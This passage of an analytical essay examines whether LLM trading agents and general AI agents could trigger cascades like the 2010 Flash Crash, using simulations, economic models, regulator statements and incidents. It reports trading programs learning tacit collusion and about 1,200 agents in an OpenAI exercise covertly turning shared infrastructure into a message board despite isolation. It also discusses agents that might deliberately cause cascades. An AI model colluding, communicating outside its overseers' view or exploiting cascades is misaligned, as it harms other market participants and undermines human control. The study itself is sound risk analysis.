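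Professional firms have moved more slowly. In a survey that the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in October 2026, 80% of full-survey respondents used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports. These figures cover financial businesses in general. In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech she gave as the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden cited a practitioners' review suggesting that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. She added that this could change quickly.

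With so few agents trading, market records can't yet show whether they would repeat the events of 2010. The evidence comes from simulations.

### How three models handled one holding

Wang and Saxena first measured what language models do with a single investment. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek's V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received 108 market descriptions, three times each. Each description gave recent prices and the model's own position, which was 300 shares that it had either just bought or was holding at a 3% loss. Half of the descriptions also contained an unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The model had to reply with one order to buy, sell or hold.

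The researchers also tested four hoaxes that had moved real markets. One was a fake press release in 2000 that wiped $2.2 billion off the market value of Emulex, a US technology company, in 16 minutes. Another was the 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account.

| Situation | Luna sells | DeepSeek sells | Gemini sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC investigation headline | 77% | 100% | 100% |
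| Falling price only, holding at a loss | Never | 89% after a 6% fall | Up to 33% |
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon | Almost never | 99% | 90% |
| Fake tweet from the drug company Eli Lilly | Never | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold on the SEC headline, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. The results changed little with different wording or with a prompt in which analysts summarised the market and a risk manager urged caution.

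Luna's replies about the tweet and the Pentagon report usually noted that the item needed confirmation. Gemini was less reliably cautious. When the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", it sold 96% of the time. Gemini had apparently memorized the event, which would not help it detect a new hoax.

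### One headline, 400 agents

Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of agents that decide in these proportions into a simulated market. One stock, worth $100 a share, trades for an hour in one-second steps. Net selling lowers the price. Other investors, called value traders, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. As the market becomes more volatile, each sale moves the price more, up to five times as much, which imitates the thinning order book of 2010.

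Each agent manages 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, at a different moment from the others. The researchers took this interval from TradingAgents, a popular open-source design that takes more than four minutes to make one decision even in its fastest configuration.

The SEC headline alone lowers the price by 0.1%. Wang and Saxena count a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. The headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% of runs with 200. With 300 or more agents, it caused a crash in every run, whichever of the three models the agents used. In a typical run with 400 agents, the price stayed at $100 until the first orders arrived, dropped to about $91, and recovered within minutes.

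So few agents are enough because they sell faster than an ordinary seller would. If an ordinary seller sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, that is 200 a second. The value traders will buy at that rate once the price is $2.50 below $100, and in the simulation such a sale lowers the price by about 2.6%. The 400 agents together own the same number of shares, but the headline reaches about 93% of them, and those agents sell within four minutes, at about 470 shares a second. The value traders require a discount of about $5.80 to buy at that rate.

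The average fall was even larger, at 9.6%, probably because blocks of 300 shares sometimes arrive close together and each sale moves the price more when the market is volatile. When the researchers removed the effect of volatility on price impact, 200 agents no longer caused a crash in any run. Splitting each sale into four orders also prevented crashes with 200 agents, but not with 400.

The investors whose agents sold were the main losers. With 400 agents, they ended up 5.2% worse off than if they had kept their shares. Someone who had bet against the share before posting the headline would have made money.

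This experiment is therefore an imperfect match for the argument from precedent, which depends on a result that nobody chose. Here the person who wrote the headline chose the result, so the case is closer to the 2013 hoax than to the 2010 crash. The experiment does show that an attacker needn't break into any agent, because agents that work normally will sell in response to the headline.

### Crashes without an attacker

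Two other experiments had no hoax. In the first, an ordinary seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowers the price by 2.6% when no agents are present. The same sale led to a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in 94% with 300, although no participant tried to cause a crash or made an obvious mistake.

The second experiment used a larger sale to match the size of the 2010 fall. Without any agents, the sale lowered the price by 9.2%. The price fell 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and 23.7% with 800. As in the earlier example of ten selling agents, each sale made further sales more likely.

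The 400 Gemini agents deepened the same fall to only 10.8%, partly because some of them bought as the price dropped. The Luna agents didn't change the fall, however many there were. Luna had never traded on price changes alone, so a falling price could not by itself trigger more sales. A population of agents can therefore start a crash after shared news without amplifying one that starts elsewhere.

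Luna's behaviour depended on its instructions, though. Wang and Saxena added one sentence to the prompt describing the investor, such as a long-term saver, a cautious retiree or a momentum trader who follows recent price movements. With a mixture of five such investors, 400 Luna agents deepened the 9.2% fall to 12.7%, and the smaller sale led to a flash crash in every run. The momentum traders' agents sold when the price fell, as a momentum trader would want. Testing Luna with only a neutral prompt would have missed this effect.

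### Four minutes, not microseconds

High-frequency traders in 2010 could buy and resell within milliseconds, but the agents in these simulations are slower than many people, who can read a headline and sell a share in less than four minutes. The agents crash the market because their orders arrive together, faster than the value traders can absorb them.

Wang and Saxena tested this by giving each agent its own decision interval, from one to ten minutes. After the fake headline, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs, down from 100%. With 600 agents, crashes occurred in 97% of runs. Spreading the decisions out therefore raises the number of agents needed to cause a crash but doesn't remove the danger.

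Speed still matters when agents decide minutes apart. When DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the price fell 35.9% instead of 9.2%. More of the agents could react to one another's sales before the value traders had finished buying. Faster models would therefore make this kind of crash worse unless something else slowed the selling.

### Why the exchange's pause did not start

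The researchers also added Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), the US system of price bands and trading pauses for individual stocks. The fake headline did not trigger a pause in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents.

The band moved down with the price. Suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The average over the last five minutes is $96.80, because the price was $100 for one of those minutes and averaged $96 for the other four. The lower edge of a 5% band around that average is $91.96, so the band still allows a price of $92. In the simulation with LULD, 400 DeepSeek agents lowered the price by 8.2% on average.

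The price in this example is only four cents inside the band. The real system updates its reference price in steps, so the real band would lag slightly behind the simulated one and might catch some of these falls. But the result is consistent with LULD's design, which limits how fast a price can fall but not how far.

In the simulated crash as large as the one in 2010, limit up-limit down (LULD) rules did pause trading about twice per run. The pauses helped, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%.

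### Controls outside the model

Wang and Saxena tested three safeguards that a broker or the agent's developer could add. The first freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within 60 seconds. The second caps each position and stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. Both are ordinary rules that run without calling the language model. The third lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

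| Safeguard | Fake headline | Smaller sale | 2010-sized fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze on new orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

A second source stops the hoax only if it is accurate, and it can't help when agents are reacting to prices. When a second outlet copied the false story and half of the 400 agents believed it, the market still crashed in 88% of runs. The freeze and the loss limits together prevented a crash even then.

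When an agent reaches the loss limit, it stops trading and keeps its shares. Wang and Saxena also tested a stop-loss order that sold the shares at the same 3% loss, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits. When hundreds of investors use the same rule, selling after a 3% loss is much more dangerous than holding, even though a small investor might reasonably think it more cautious.

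Freezing the agents did not trap their owners in a falling share, even when the bad news was true. When the company's value dropped by 8%, uncontrolled agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners lost more than investors who kept their shares. With the freeze and the loss limits, the price settled close to the new value. The main drawback was false alarms, which stopped DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times in a calm hour and Gemini agents 2.4 times, because the agents' own trades could look like the start of a crash.

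These safeguards are uncommon in published designs. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading agents and found that no paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Code was public for seven of the 15, and none of the seven enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. But the released programs don't place real orders, so this is weak evidence about the controls at Robinhood or professional trading firms.

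The simulation probably overstates the benefit of a freeze, because its value traders keep buying however far the price falls and the AI agents supply few of the bids. In 2010 and 2015, prices collapsed partly because the firms that normally supplied bids had stopped trading. If AI agents come to supply many of a market's bids, freezing them all at once could cause the same shortage.

### Millions of clients and two opinions

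The selling in the simulated crashes ended within minutes. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, models a slower danger, in which AI agents manage the savings of millions of clients over months and years. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors, 62% of whom had already used AI tools for investment decisions.

Most of these tools are built on a few models, and one company accounted for 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026. This is a monoculture, in which many agents depend on the same or similar models and so make the same mistakes. Models from different companies also agree. Kohli cites research in which two leading models' judgements of market news had a correlation of 0.78, and in which language models expected recent price movements to continue about three times as strongly as human forecasters did.

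Kohli expresses the result as an effective number of independent decision-makers. For a very large number of clients, it is

N = 1 / [(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

Here h is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from clients' personal circumstances, which Kohli sets at 0.4. ρ is the share of the models' own variation that is common to all companies, estimated at 0.48. H is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares, a measure of market concentration, and is 0.66 for chatbots. The formula gives 1 / (0.6 × 0.82), or about 2.0. Even with many millions of clients, their average opinion varies about as much as the average opinion of two independent investors.

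More AI companies would help only a little. Even if clients spread evenly across an unlimited number of models, H would be zero and N would rise only to 3.5, because the models would still share part of their views. Kohli calls this limit the monoculture floor.

### Shared opinions and shared selling rules

In Kohli's simulations, agents with a shared opinion mostly move money from one company's shares to another's. This crowds them into particular companies but causes little selling of the market as a whole, so the simulations don't support the conclusion that a more concentrated AI industry makes market crashes worse.

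The market-wide selling comes from automatic risk rules. In the model, half of the agents reduce their clients' holdings when prices become volatile, and 30% halve a client's holdings after that client has lost 15%. These rules form a loop like the one in 1987. Kohli's liquidation multiplier has the same formula as in that example, 1/(1 − r), where r is the further percentage fall that follows each 1% fall.

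For example, suppose AI agents manage a tenth of the market, and all use the portfolio insurance rule described earlier, under which a fund sold $16 million of shares after losing $4 million. A 1% fall makes them sell 4% of their clients' holdings, or 0.4% of the market. If selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 1%, then r is 0.4 and a 1% fall grows to 1.67%. If agents managed a quarter of the market, r would reach 1 and the selling would no longer fade out by itself.

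Kohli's full model is less alarming because each additional sale moves prices less than the one before. Loops therefore die out, and Kohli found no explosive threshold for agents managing between 1% and 15% of the market. Losses still grow with the agents' share. When agents managed 1% of the market, there was a 1% chance that they would cause a five-day fall larger than 0.62%. When they managed 15%, there was the same chance of a fall larger than 2.16%.

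These falls were between 1.47 and 1.90 times as large as with older automated advisers that worked from the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month, with reviews spread across different days. The estimate is imprecise. For agents managing 5% of the market, the ratio is 1.82, plus or minus 0.79. In Kohli's replays of past crises, agents managing a tenth of the market made the fall of early 2020 about 8.6 percentage points deeper. They did not deepen the slower fall of 2008, because they sold early and began to buy again before prices reached their low.

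Kohli tested several remedies:

- Spreading clients over more AI companies changed the extreme falls by just 0.2%.
- Adding random variation to the agents' opinions made matters worse.
- A combination of three changes reduced the extreme falls by 63%, with no measurable cost to clients. Clients' risk rules had different trigger levels, agents spread their sales over several days, and a circuit breaker limited the agents' combined participation in the market.

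Different trigger levels help for the same reason that wider gaps between the limits would break the chain of ten selling agents.

Having more AI companies does protect against the separate danger of one company's model going wrong or falling under an attacker's control. False pessimism lowered the market by about 1.05% when it was in the dominant model and by 0.19% when it was in one of ten equal models.

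Wang and Saxena's results suggest that the benefit of diversity depends on whether agents respond differently to the same signal, which can't be judged from the number of companies. When a third of the simulated agents used each of the three models, the 2010-sized fall deepened to 12.8% instead of 17.3%, because Luna doesn't sell on price changes. Diversity didn't help against the fake headline because all three models reacted to it in the same way, and 400 mixed agents crashed the market in every run.

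### Traders that learn to hold back

Agents can also coordinate without being told to. The economists Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their traders are simpler programs than language models. They learn by trial and error, and each aims only to maximise its own profit. They all have useful information about an asset's value, and they cannot communicate.

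If such traders compete hard, each places large orders, so the price quickly reflects what they know and little profit is left. They would all earn more if they all placed smaller orders, as a cartel would. Dou and colleagues found that the programs often learned to do this, for one of two reasons.

The first resembles a threat. When there is little random trading, an unusual price movement suggests that somebody has traded aggressively. The programs learn on their own to respond by trading aggressively for a while, which removes the gain from trading more aggressively than the others.

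The second reason is a flaw in how the programs learn, which appears when random trading makes profits noisy. Suppose large orders earn $10 on average but sometimes lose $90, while small orders reliably earn $8. A program whose first few large orders lose money stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct its low estimate. The opposite mistake corrects itself, because a program that overestimates large orders keeps placing them, and the results bring its estimate down. Over time, all the programs drift towards small orders and higher joint profits.

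In the first case the programs have learned a clever strategy, and in the second they share a blind spot, but either way prices carry less information and everyone else trades on worse terms. A rule against agreements between traders would be hard to apply, because there is no agreement.

This is an emergent outcome, but it is very different from a flash crash. It builds up slowly, causes no visible disruption, and benefits the programs' owners, who might not want to stop it even if they noticed. The programs also need a very large number of repeated rounds in a stable market to learn this behavior, and real traders don't have those conditions.

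### How far to trust the simulations

The number of agents needed for a crash depends on the size of the market. Wang and Saxena's simulated market resembles that of a thinly traded share, where selling $12 million in ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. In a market five times as deep, a crash required 1,500 agents, which the researchers note is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the same share, while customers trying out a new service may entrust much less to it and choose many different shares. A crash in the shares of a large company such as Microsoft would require far more agents.

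The agents' behaviour was based on nine answers from each model in each market situation. When the researchers resampled those answers, the agents deepened the 2010-sized fall by almost the same amount. The result for the smaller sale was much less certain, with 300 DeepSeek agents causing a crash in anywhere from 40% to 100% of runs. The researchers also had Luna make every decision live for ten minutes after the headline, while showing it the prices its own agents had moved. Two hundred agents crashed the market in nine of ten runs, as before.

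Both simulations leave out parts of a real market that could make a crash worse or milder. Wang and Saxena's simulation has one stock on one exchange, so arbitrage can't bring in buyers from another market or spread the selling to it. Kohli's advances one day at a time, so it can't show what happens within an hour. Neither simulation lets people change their strategies after seeing a crash, as traders and exchanges did after 2010.

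The simulations are better evidence of how a crash can happen than of how likely one is. Prices crashed after the headline in every run with 400 agents under nearly all the conditions that Wang and Saxena tried, including different market depths and a mixture of models. The chance of such a crash in New York or London depends on how many agents hold the same share and how much of it they hold.

### What regulators have said

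In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, as Les Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, reported. Hall had already described the possible danger in May 2024, in a speech called *Monsters in the deep?* He warned that trading agents might amplify shocks or collude in ways that escape detection, and that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*

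The Bank's tone changed in 2026. Breeden told central bankers in June that if agents respond similarly to the same triggers, they could amplify volatility in a crisis. She asked whether markets need new guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She said that regulators' frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that it probably isn't realistic to have a person check every action. Seers (2026) presented this as a departure from years of insisting that the existing rules were enough.

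Most agents in the simulated crashes did what a cautious investor might want, so the word "faulty" is too narrow. The Financial Policy Committee took a broader view in November. According to Business Quarter, it accepted that harm could arise even when each system pursues its intended objectives, though it considered the use of agents in critical financial functions still limited. Earlier that month, Hall again warned that autonomous trading agents could behave collusively, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

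Breeden also raised the possibility of building public policy objectives into the agents' own goals. An agent might then keep buying in a crisis when its owner would rather it stopped. That could address the withdrawal of bids that did so much damage in 2010, but the agent would no longer just follow its owner's instructions, and customers might choose an agent that did.

The Bank is also running experiments with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in which language-model agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes the work as ongoing. The partners want to compare these agents with rule-based ones, find out what makes them act alike, and test ways to influence their behaviour.

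In June 2026, seven House Democrats sent 13 questions about AI trading agents to Paul Atkins, the chairman of the US SEC, and asked for answers by 31 July (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked, among other things, whether the SEC had evaluated the risk of herding among agents with similar training data, whether it had assessed the danger that agents would act on false information or social media rumours, and whether it had required or recommended limits on funding, positions or order sizes.

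The Market Access Rule would probably not stop the sales in Wang and Saxena's simulation, because an order to sell 300 shares that a customer owns neither exceeds the customer's limits nor looks like a mistake. A broker could still run the freeze and the loss limits, since it can see prices and its customers' positions without reading anything the model writes. But the legislators point out in their letter that brokers may not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents their customers connect, according to the disclosures for these services.

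## Would general AI agents outside finance behave in the same way?

According to premise 6 of the argument from precedent, AI agents that book travel, buy supplies or run websites will share the features of the programs that traded on 6 May 2010. The evidence for and against this premise comes from comparing markets with other settings and from a few incidents and experiments.

### What writers on AI take from the crash

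In *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on the dangers of highly intelligent machines, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a sell program in the crash that treated heavy trading as a sign of plentiful buyers and therefore sold faster (quoted in Steve Grossi's 2016 review). He probably gives this feedback loop too much weight, since it had most of its effect after the market's low, but his main concern is how literally programs follow instructions. "The algorithm just does what it does", he writes, and it will normally continue however absurd the result looks to people.

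Later writers emphasise interaction more. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) attributes the crash partly to trading algorithms that each worked as intended. It compares them with social media programs that recommend whatever keeps users engaged and, by doing so, may make a society more polarised. Hammond and colleagues point out that feedback loops also cause wars and ecological disasters, and that flash crashes stand out for their speed.

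These two readings suggest different remedies. If the trouble in 2010 was a program too simple to detect that its instruction no longer made sense, a more intelligent agent would be safer. More intelligence might not help if the trouble was the way the programs affected one another.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider how far damage could spread from an economy in which AI agents buy and sell services among themselves. They call such an economy permeable if trouble inside it can reach the human economy, and they expect a permeable one to emerge by accident unless people design something else. They treat the Flash Crash as a "critical cautionary tale" about this risk. They also present it as a product of high-frequency trading, which is a stronger claim than the account records support.

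*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes a fictional disaster in July 2028. A bug disables a major internet provider, and companies' agents rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other providers mistake the surge of requests for a cyberattack and lock out new customers. Companies then switch on their own servers, which sharply raises electricity demand, and power utilities' agents impose blackouts. Self-driving cars stop in the road and block ambulances, even though every agent is "doing exactly what it's meant to".

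Each added step makes a story like this less likely. If each of five steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance of happening. But many other chains are possible, and the essay criticizes governments for having barely begun to look for them.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, in which society relies on AI more and more until some event causes a catastrophe. Automated trading took years to become established, and the market then collapsed in minutes. The build-up is a reasonable parallel, but the outcome is not. Exchanges and regulators were still in charge of the market that evening, and Chin accepts that nobody lost their life or autonomy.

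### Andrew Critch's slower disasters

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has written about failures among many agents in which no single person or machine is the cause. His 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes a "flash war" and a "flash economy", but its argument is based on competition between countries and between companies. In the paper *TASRA* (2023), Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell classify the Flash Crash itself under "diffusion of responsibility", their term for harm from technology for which no single group is mainly accountable.

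The central idea in Critch's 2021 post is a process that continues no matter which agents carry out its steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Changing one agent therefore achieves little, and it may be easier to change the conditions that all of them face.

The Flash Crash does not fit this description well, because a slower sale by one mutual fund company would probably have prevented it. The race for speed that preceded the crash fits better. If one trading firm had refused to buy faster machines, its competitors would have taken its trades.

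Both works tell the story of a "production web", a group of fully automated companies that trade mainly with one another. Companies that keep human managers are slower and fail. The automated ones supply cheap goods for years, then use up farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

This story goes beyond what the crash can support, because it drops premise 2, that each agent roughly obeys its principal. The companies' real objectives are opaque patterns that their software learned from human managers, and these objectives conflict with human survival. An agent that served its shareholders would try to protect the air they breathe. Competition would eliminate such agents only if protecting the air cost their companies a lot.

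### A textbook for $23.7 million

A well-documented loop outside finance involved only two programs. In 2011 a colleague of the biologist Michael Eisen looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he watched the prices rise and worked out the two sellers' rules:

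1. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its competitor, bordeebook.
2. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

Each full round of repricing multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. At one round a day, a $100 book costs more than $1,000 after ten days and more than $1 million after 39. The more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's program lowered its own to $134.97 in response.

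Each rule made sense on its own. One seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guesses that the other, bordeebook, didn't own a copy and planned to buy one if a customer ordered it, so it needed a margin. Prices rose without limit only because the two factors multiplied to more than 1. If bordeebook had used a factor of 1.001, the product would have been just under 1, and both prices would have fallen slowly.

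This case satisfies premises 1 to 4 of the argument from precedent, because two sellers each used a program that did as instructed, the programs reacted to each other, and neither seller wanted the result. It doesn't satisfy premise 5. The loop took one step a day, so either seller had plenty of time to stop it, and it continued because nobody was checking. People can lose control of even a slow loop if they aren't watching it. But this one did little harm, since buyers could ignore the price.

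Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted the outcome by multiplying two numbers. Pairs of AI models are harder to predict. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration in which Fort connected two OpenAI models, GPT-4V and DALL-E 3, in a loop. Whether the outputs were stable depended on the first input.

### Markets and general agents compared

| Feature | Markets in May 2010 | General AI agents | More exposed to a cascade |
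|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Thousandths of a second | Often seconds or minutes per step | Markets |
| Coupling | Every order changes a book that others watch | Loose for most tasks, tight where agents share servers or supplies | Markets |
| Shared signal | Price | Often none, sometimes news, traffic or stock levels | Markets |
| Similarity | Separate code, some similar strategies | Many agents built on a few models | General agents |
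| Competition | Intense, largely over speed | Varies with the task | Markets |
| Possible actions | Buy, sell, quote, cancel | Much of what a person can do on a computer | General agents |
| Recovery | Most prices back within half an hour | Depends on what was damaged | General agents |

On this comparison, a cascade is more likely in a market, but one among general agents could be harder to anticipate and to repair.

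**Speed.** Most general agents act more slowly than trading programs, which gives people more time to react. However, Hammond and colleagues cite mathematical models in which a mostly slow system changes abruptly because a few of its parts are fast. Having a little time to react may not be enough either. They also describe a US missile defence system that shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

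Chin applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are normal in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, such as a stock market, trouble in one part reaches the others before anyone can contain it. Unless they need the same cloud provider, an assistant planning a holiday and another drafting a contract have almost nothing to do with each other.

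Suppose five cloud providers can each handle 100 units of traffic. One fails, and its customers' agents move their traffic evenly to the other four. If each provider was carrying 75 units, the other four now carry about 94 each and keep running. If each was carrying 85, the other four would need to carry about 106 each, and they all fail. The agents behave identically in both cases, but the outcome differs because spare capacity absorbs the redirected traffic, as waiting bids in an order book absorb sell orders.

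Price is an unusual shared signal because it combines everyone's actions into one number that everyone watches. Most work has no equivalent, which is a good reason to expect fewer cascades outside markets. Some work does have a shared signal, though, such as available capacity in the cloud example. In the Amazon case, each program watched only its competitor's price, and that was enough to cause a cascade.

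**Similarity.** Hammond and colleagues warn that synchronised behaviour could become much worse if a few models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. Outside trading, agents built on the same model usually have different tasks and information, but their similarity becomes dangerous when they all face the same unusual event.

**Competition** pushed trading firms to act faster, and it could do the same elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues describe two AI personal assistants that want the same holiday accommodation for different families. They bargain until one gives way in return for a payment that it can use for something else. If faster bargaining brings better deals, families will want faster assistants, and the result could be "high-frequency negotiation".

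Competition among programs can also undermine a well-designed market. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Paes Leme and others showing that when automated bidders adapt to one another, their bids can keep shifting and never settle at those values.

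In 2010 an exchange could list every action a trading program could take on it. Nobody can write such a list for an agent that sends messages, runs code and rents servers, which makes it harder to test for dangerous combinations of actions. But having more possible actions also gives the agent more ways to help when something breaks.

### Why prices recovered, and who would do the same elsewhere

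Prices recovered in 2010 because some investors, called fundamental buyers, judged what shares were worth by a company's likely profits rather than by the last few trades. Once enough of them were paying attention, someone who thought Accenture was worth $40 could buy it for much less, and each purchase pushed the price back up.

This kind of correction has four requirements:

- Some people must be able to judge the value without relying on the signal that has gone wrong.
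- They must be able to act in a way that changes the signal.
- They must gain by doing so.
- The thing they are judging must be undamaged. Procter & Gamble was as good a business at 2:47 p.m. as it had been at 2:30.

The Amazon loop didn't meet the second requirement. Anyone who saw the textbook's price could tell it was absurd, but refusing to buy the book didn't lower the price, because neither program took sales into account. Eisen concludes that the price came down only when somebody noticed it.

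Critch and Russell tell a story in which the fourth requirement fails. Employers use an algorithm to predict whether applicants will be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find jobs, some of them steal to get by, and their arrests lead the algorithm to rate people like them as even more likely to be arrested. At first, an employer who judged applicants independently could benefit by hiring good workers whom others reject, like an investor who buys underpriced shares. But by the end the cascade has made some of the predictions true, so there is no earlier value to return to.

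Critch and Russell also write that people were able to intervene after the Flash Crash and reverse the damage, and that this may not always be possible. The exchanges did cancel the most extreme trades, but most of the trillion dollars came back because thousands of investors saw a chance to make money, without anyone having to organise the recovery.

Outside markets, people usually have to organise the recovery. Engineers restore a failed service, and grid operators restart a power station. There are few of these specialists, so several failures at once can overwhelm them even if the failures have separate causes. In November 2026, Americans lost access to bank accounts, flights and email in quick succession. According to Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, the outages probably weren't connected, although the weaknesses behind them might be. A cluster of failures,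 among AI agents or other systems, is therefore not in itself evidence of a cascade.

AI agents may also take over the repair work. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses a proposal by the software entrepreneur Boris Tane that agents respond first when an online service fails and call a person only when they can't solve the problem. Hochstein compares this to building an automatic control system out of what may be the most complex software people have ever made.

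Agents could repair many faults faster than people, which is a clear gain for ordinary faults. But the repairing agent may use the same model as the agent that caused the fault, so it could make the same mistake when diagnosing the problem. The repair would then lack the independent view that brought prices back in 2010.

People may also lose the ability to step in. Cartlidge applies the "ironies of automation" to high-frequency trading. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to handle rare emergencies with less practice. Heavy automation doesn't have to make a system fragile, though. Cartlidge notes that aviation has a very good safety record despite such problems and suggests that trading could learn from it.

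### Would an agent recognise a cascade?

Unlike the sell program of 2010, a general AI agent can read the news, has probably learned about flash crashes in training, and can ask its principal a question. It might have responded to the same sell order by working out that volume had risen tenfold because traders were repeatedly reselling the same contracts, and asking whether to continue. Bostrom's complaint that algorithms don't care how absurd the outcome looks would apply much less to such an agent. In the simulated markets described earlier, one of the three language models usually doubted a false news report.

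However, an agent can reason only from the information it has. In the story of July 2028, each cloud provider's agent faces a sudden flood of requests from strangers. A cyberattack is a sensible explanation, and a human engineer with the same information might well reach it. A message from the other provider saying that its servers are down would help the agent more than greater intelligence would.

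Agents that reason alike can also all be wrong at once. Suppose 1,000 agents receive the same false alarm, each has a 10% chance of believing it, and the system can absorb the reactions of 200. If their mistakes are independent, about 100 agents react, and almost never more than 130, which the system can absorb. If they are copies that respond identically, there is a 90% chance that none react and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do, which overwhelms the system. The average number of mistakes is 100 in both cases.

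Making every agent warier can make it harder for them to work together. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes an experiment in which harmful instructions could spread between agents in a realistic chemistry research setting. Defensive instructions and "vaccines" limited the spread, but the agents cooperated less efficiently.

An agent that understands a cascade may also take advantage of it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* argues that AI agents could probably exploit a cascade more flexibly than the algorithms of 2010, and might even cause one deliberately. An agent could take advantage of a cascade without being malicious. If an investor tells an agent to protect her savings, and the agent correctly predicts that everyone else is about to sell, it would follow her instruction by selling first, so its understanding of the situation would make the selling start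 sooner.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

General agents might also coordinate in ways that trading programs could not. In an OpenAI cybersecurity exercise, about 1,200 AI agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to TECH+'s *約1,200のAIエージェントはなぜ「集団暴走」したのか* (2026), a Japanese trade-press article, they turned some shared infrastructure into a message board, where they exchanged information, divided roles and assigned work. They also developed conventions for when to stop and when to run.

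Unlike the trading programs in the Flash Crash, these agents all worked for one organisation and cooperated. But the case weakens a reassuring point in the comparison above, that most general agents have little contact with one another. These agents found a way to make contact even though their designers had tried to prevent it. The trading programs of 2010 could affect each other only through orders and prices.

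The stopping convention supports either side. A cascade ends if enough agents stop, so unlike the five market makers in the earlier example, agents that can agree to stop might be able to prevent one. But an agreement that helps agents finish their task may not help outsiders, and people can't rely on a convention that they didn't set and may not know about.

OpenAI also had an advantage that will often be missing. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings:

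| Setting | Who governs the agents |
|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all of them |
| Federated governance | Several organisations share an agreed set of rules |
| Open environment | No central authority |

The exercise belongs in the top row, where one organisation can in principle change or stop every agent, yet unplanned coordination still happened. The Flash Crash belongs roughly in the middle row, because the exchanges had rules and could halt trading. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

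### Should an agent ever put others first?

If agents that each obey their own principal can together cause harm, perhaps an agent should have values of its own and sometimes hold back. This is difficult to accept only when holding back would leave the principal worse off.

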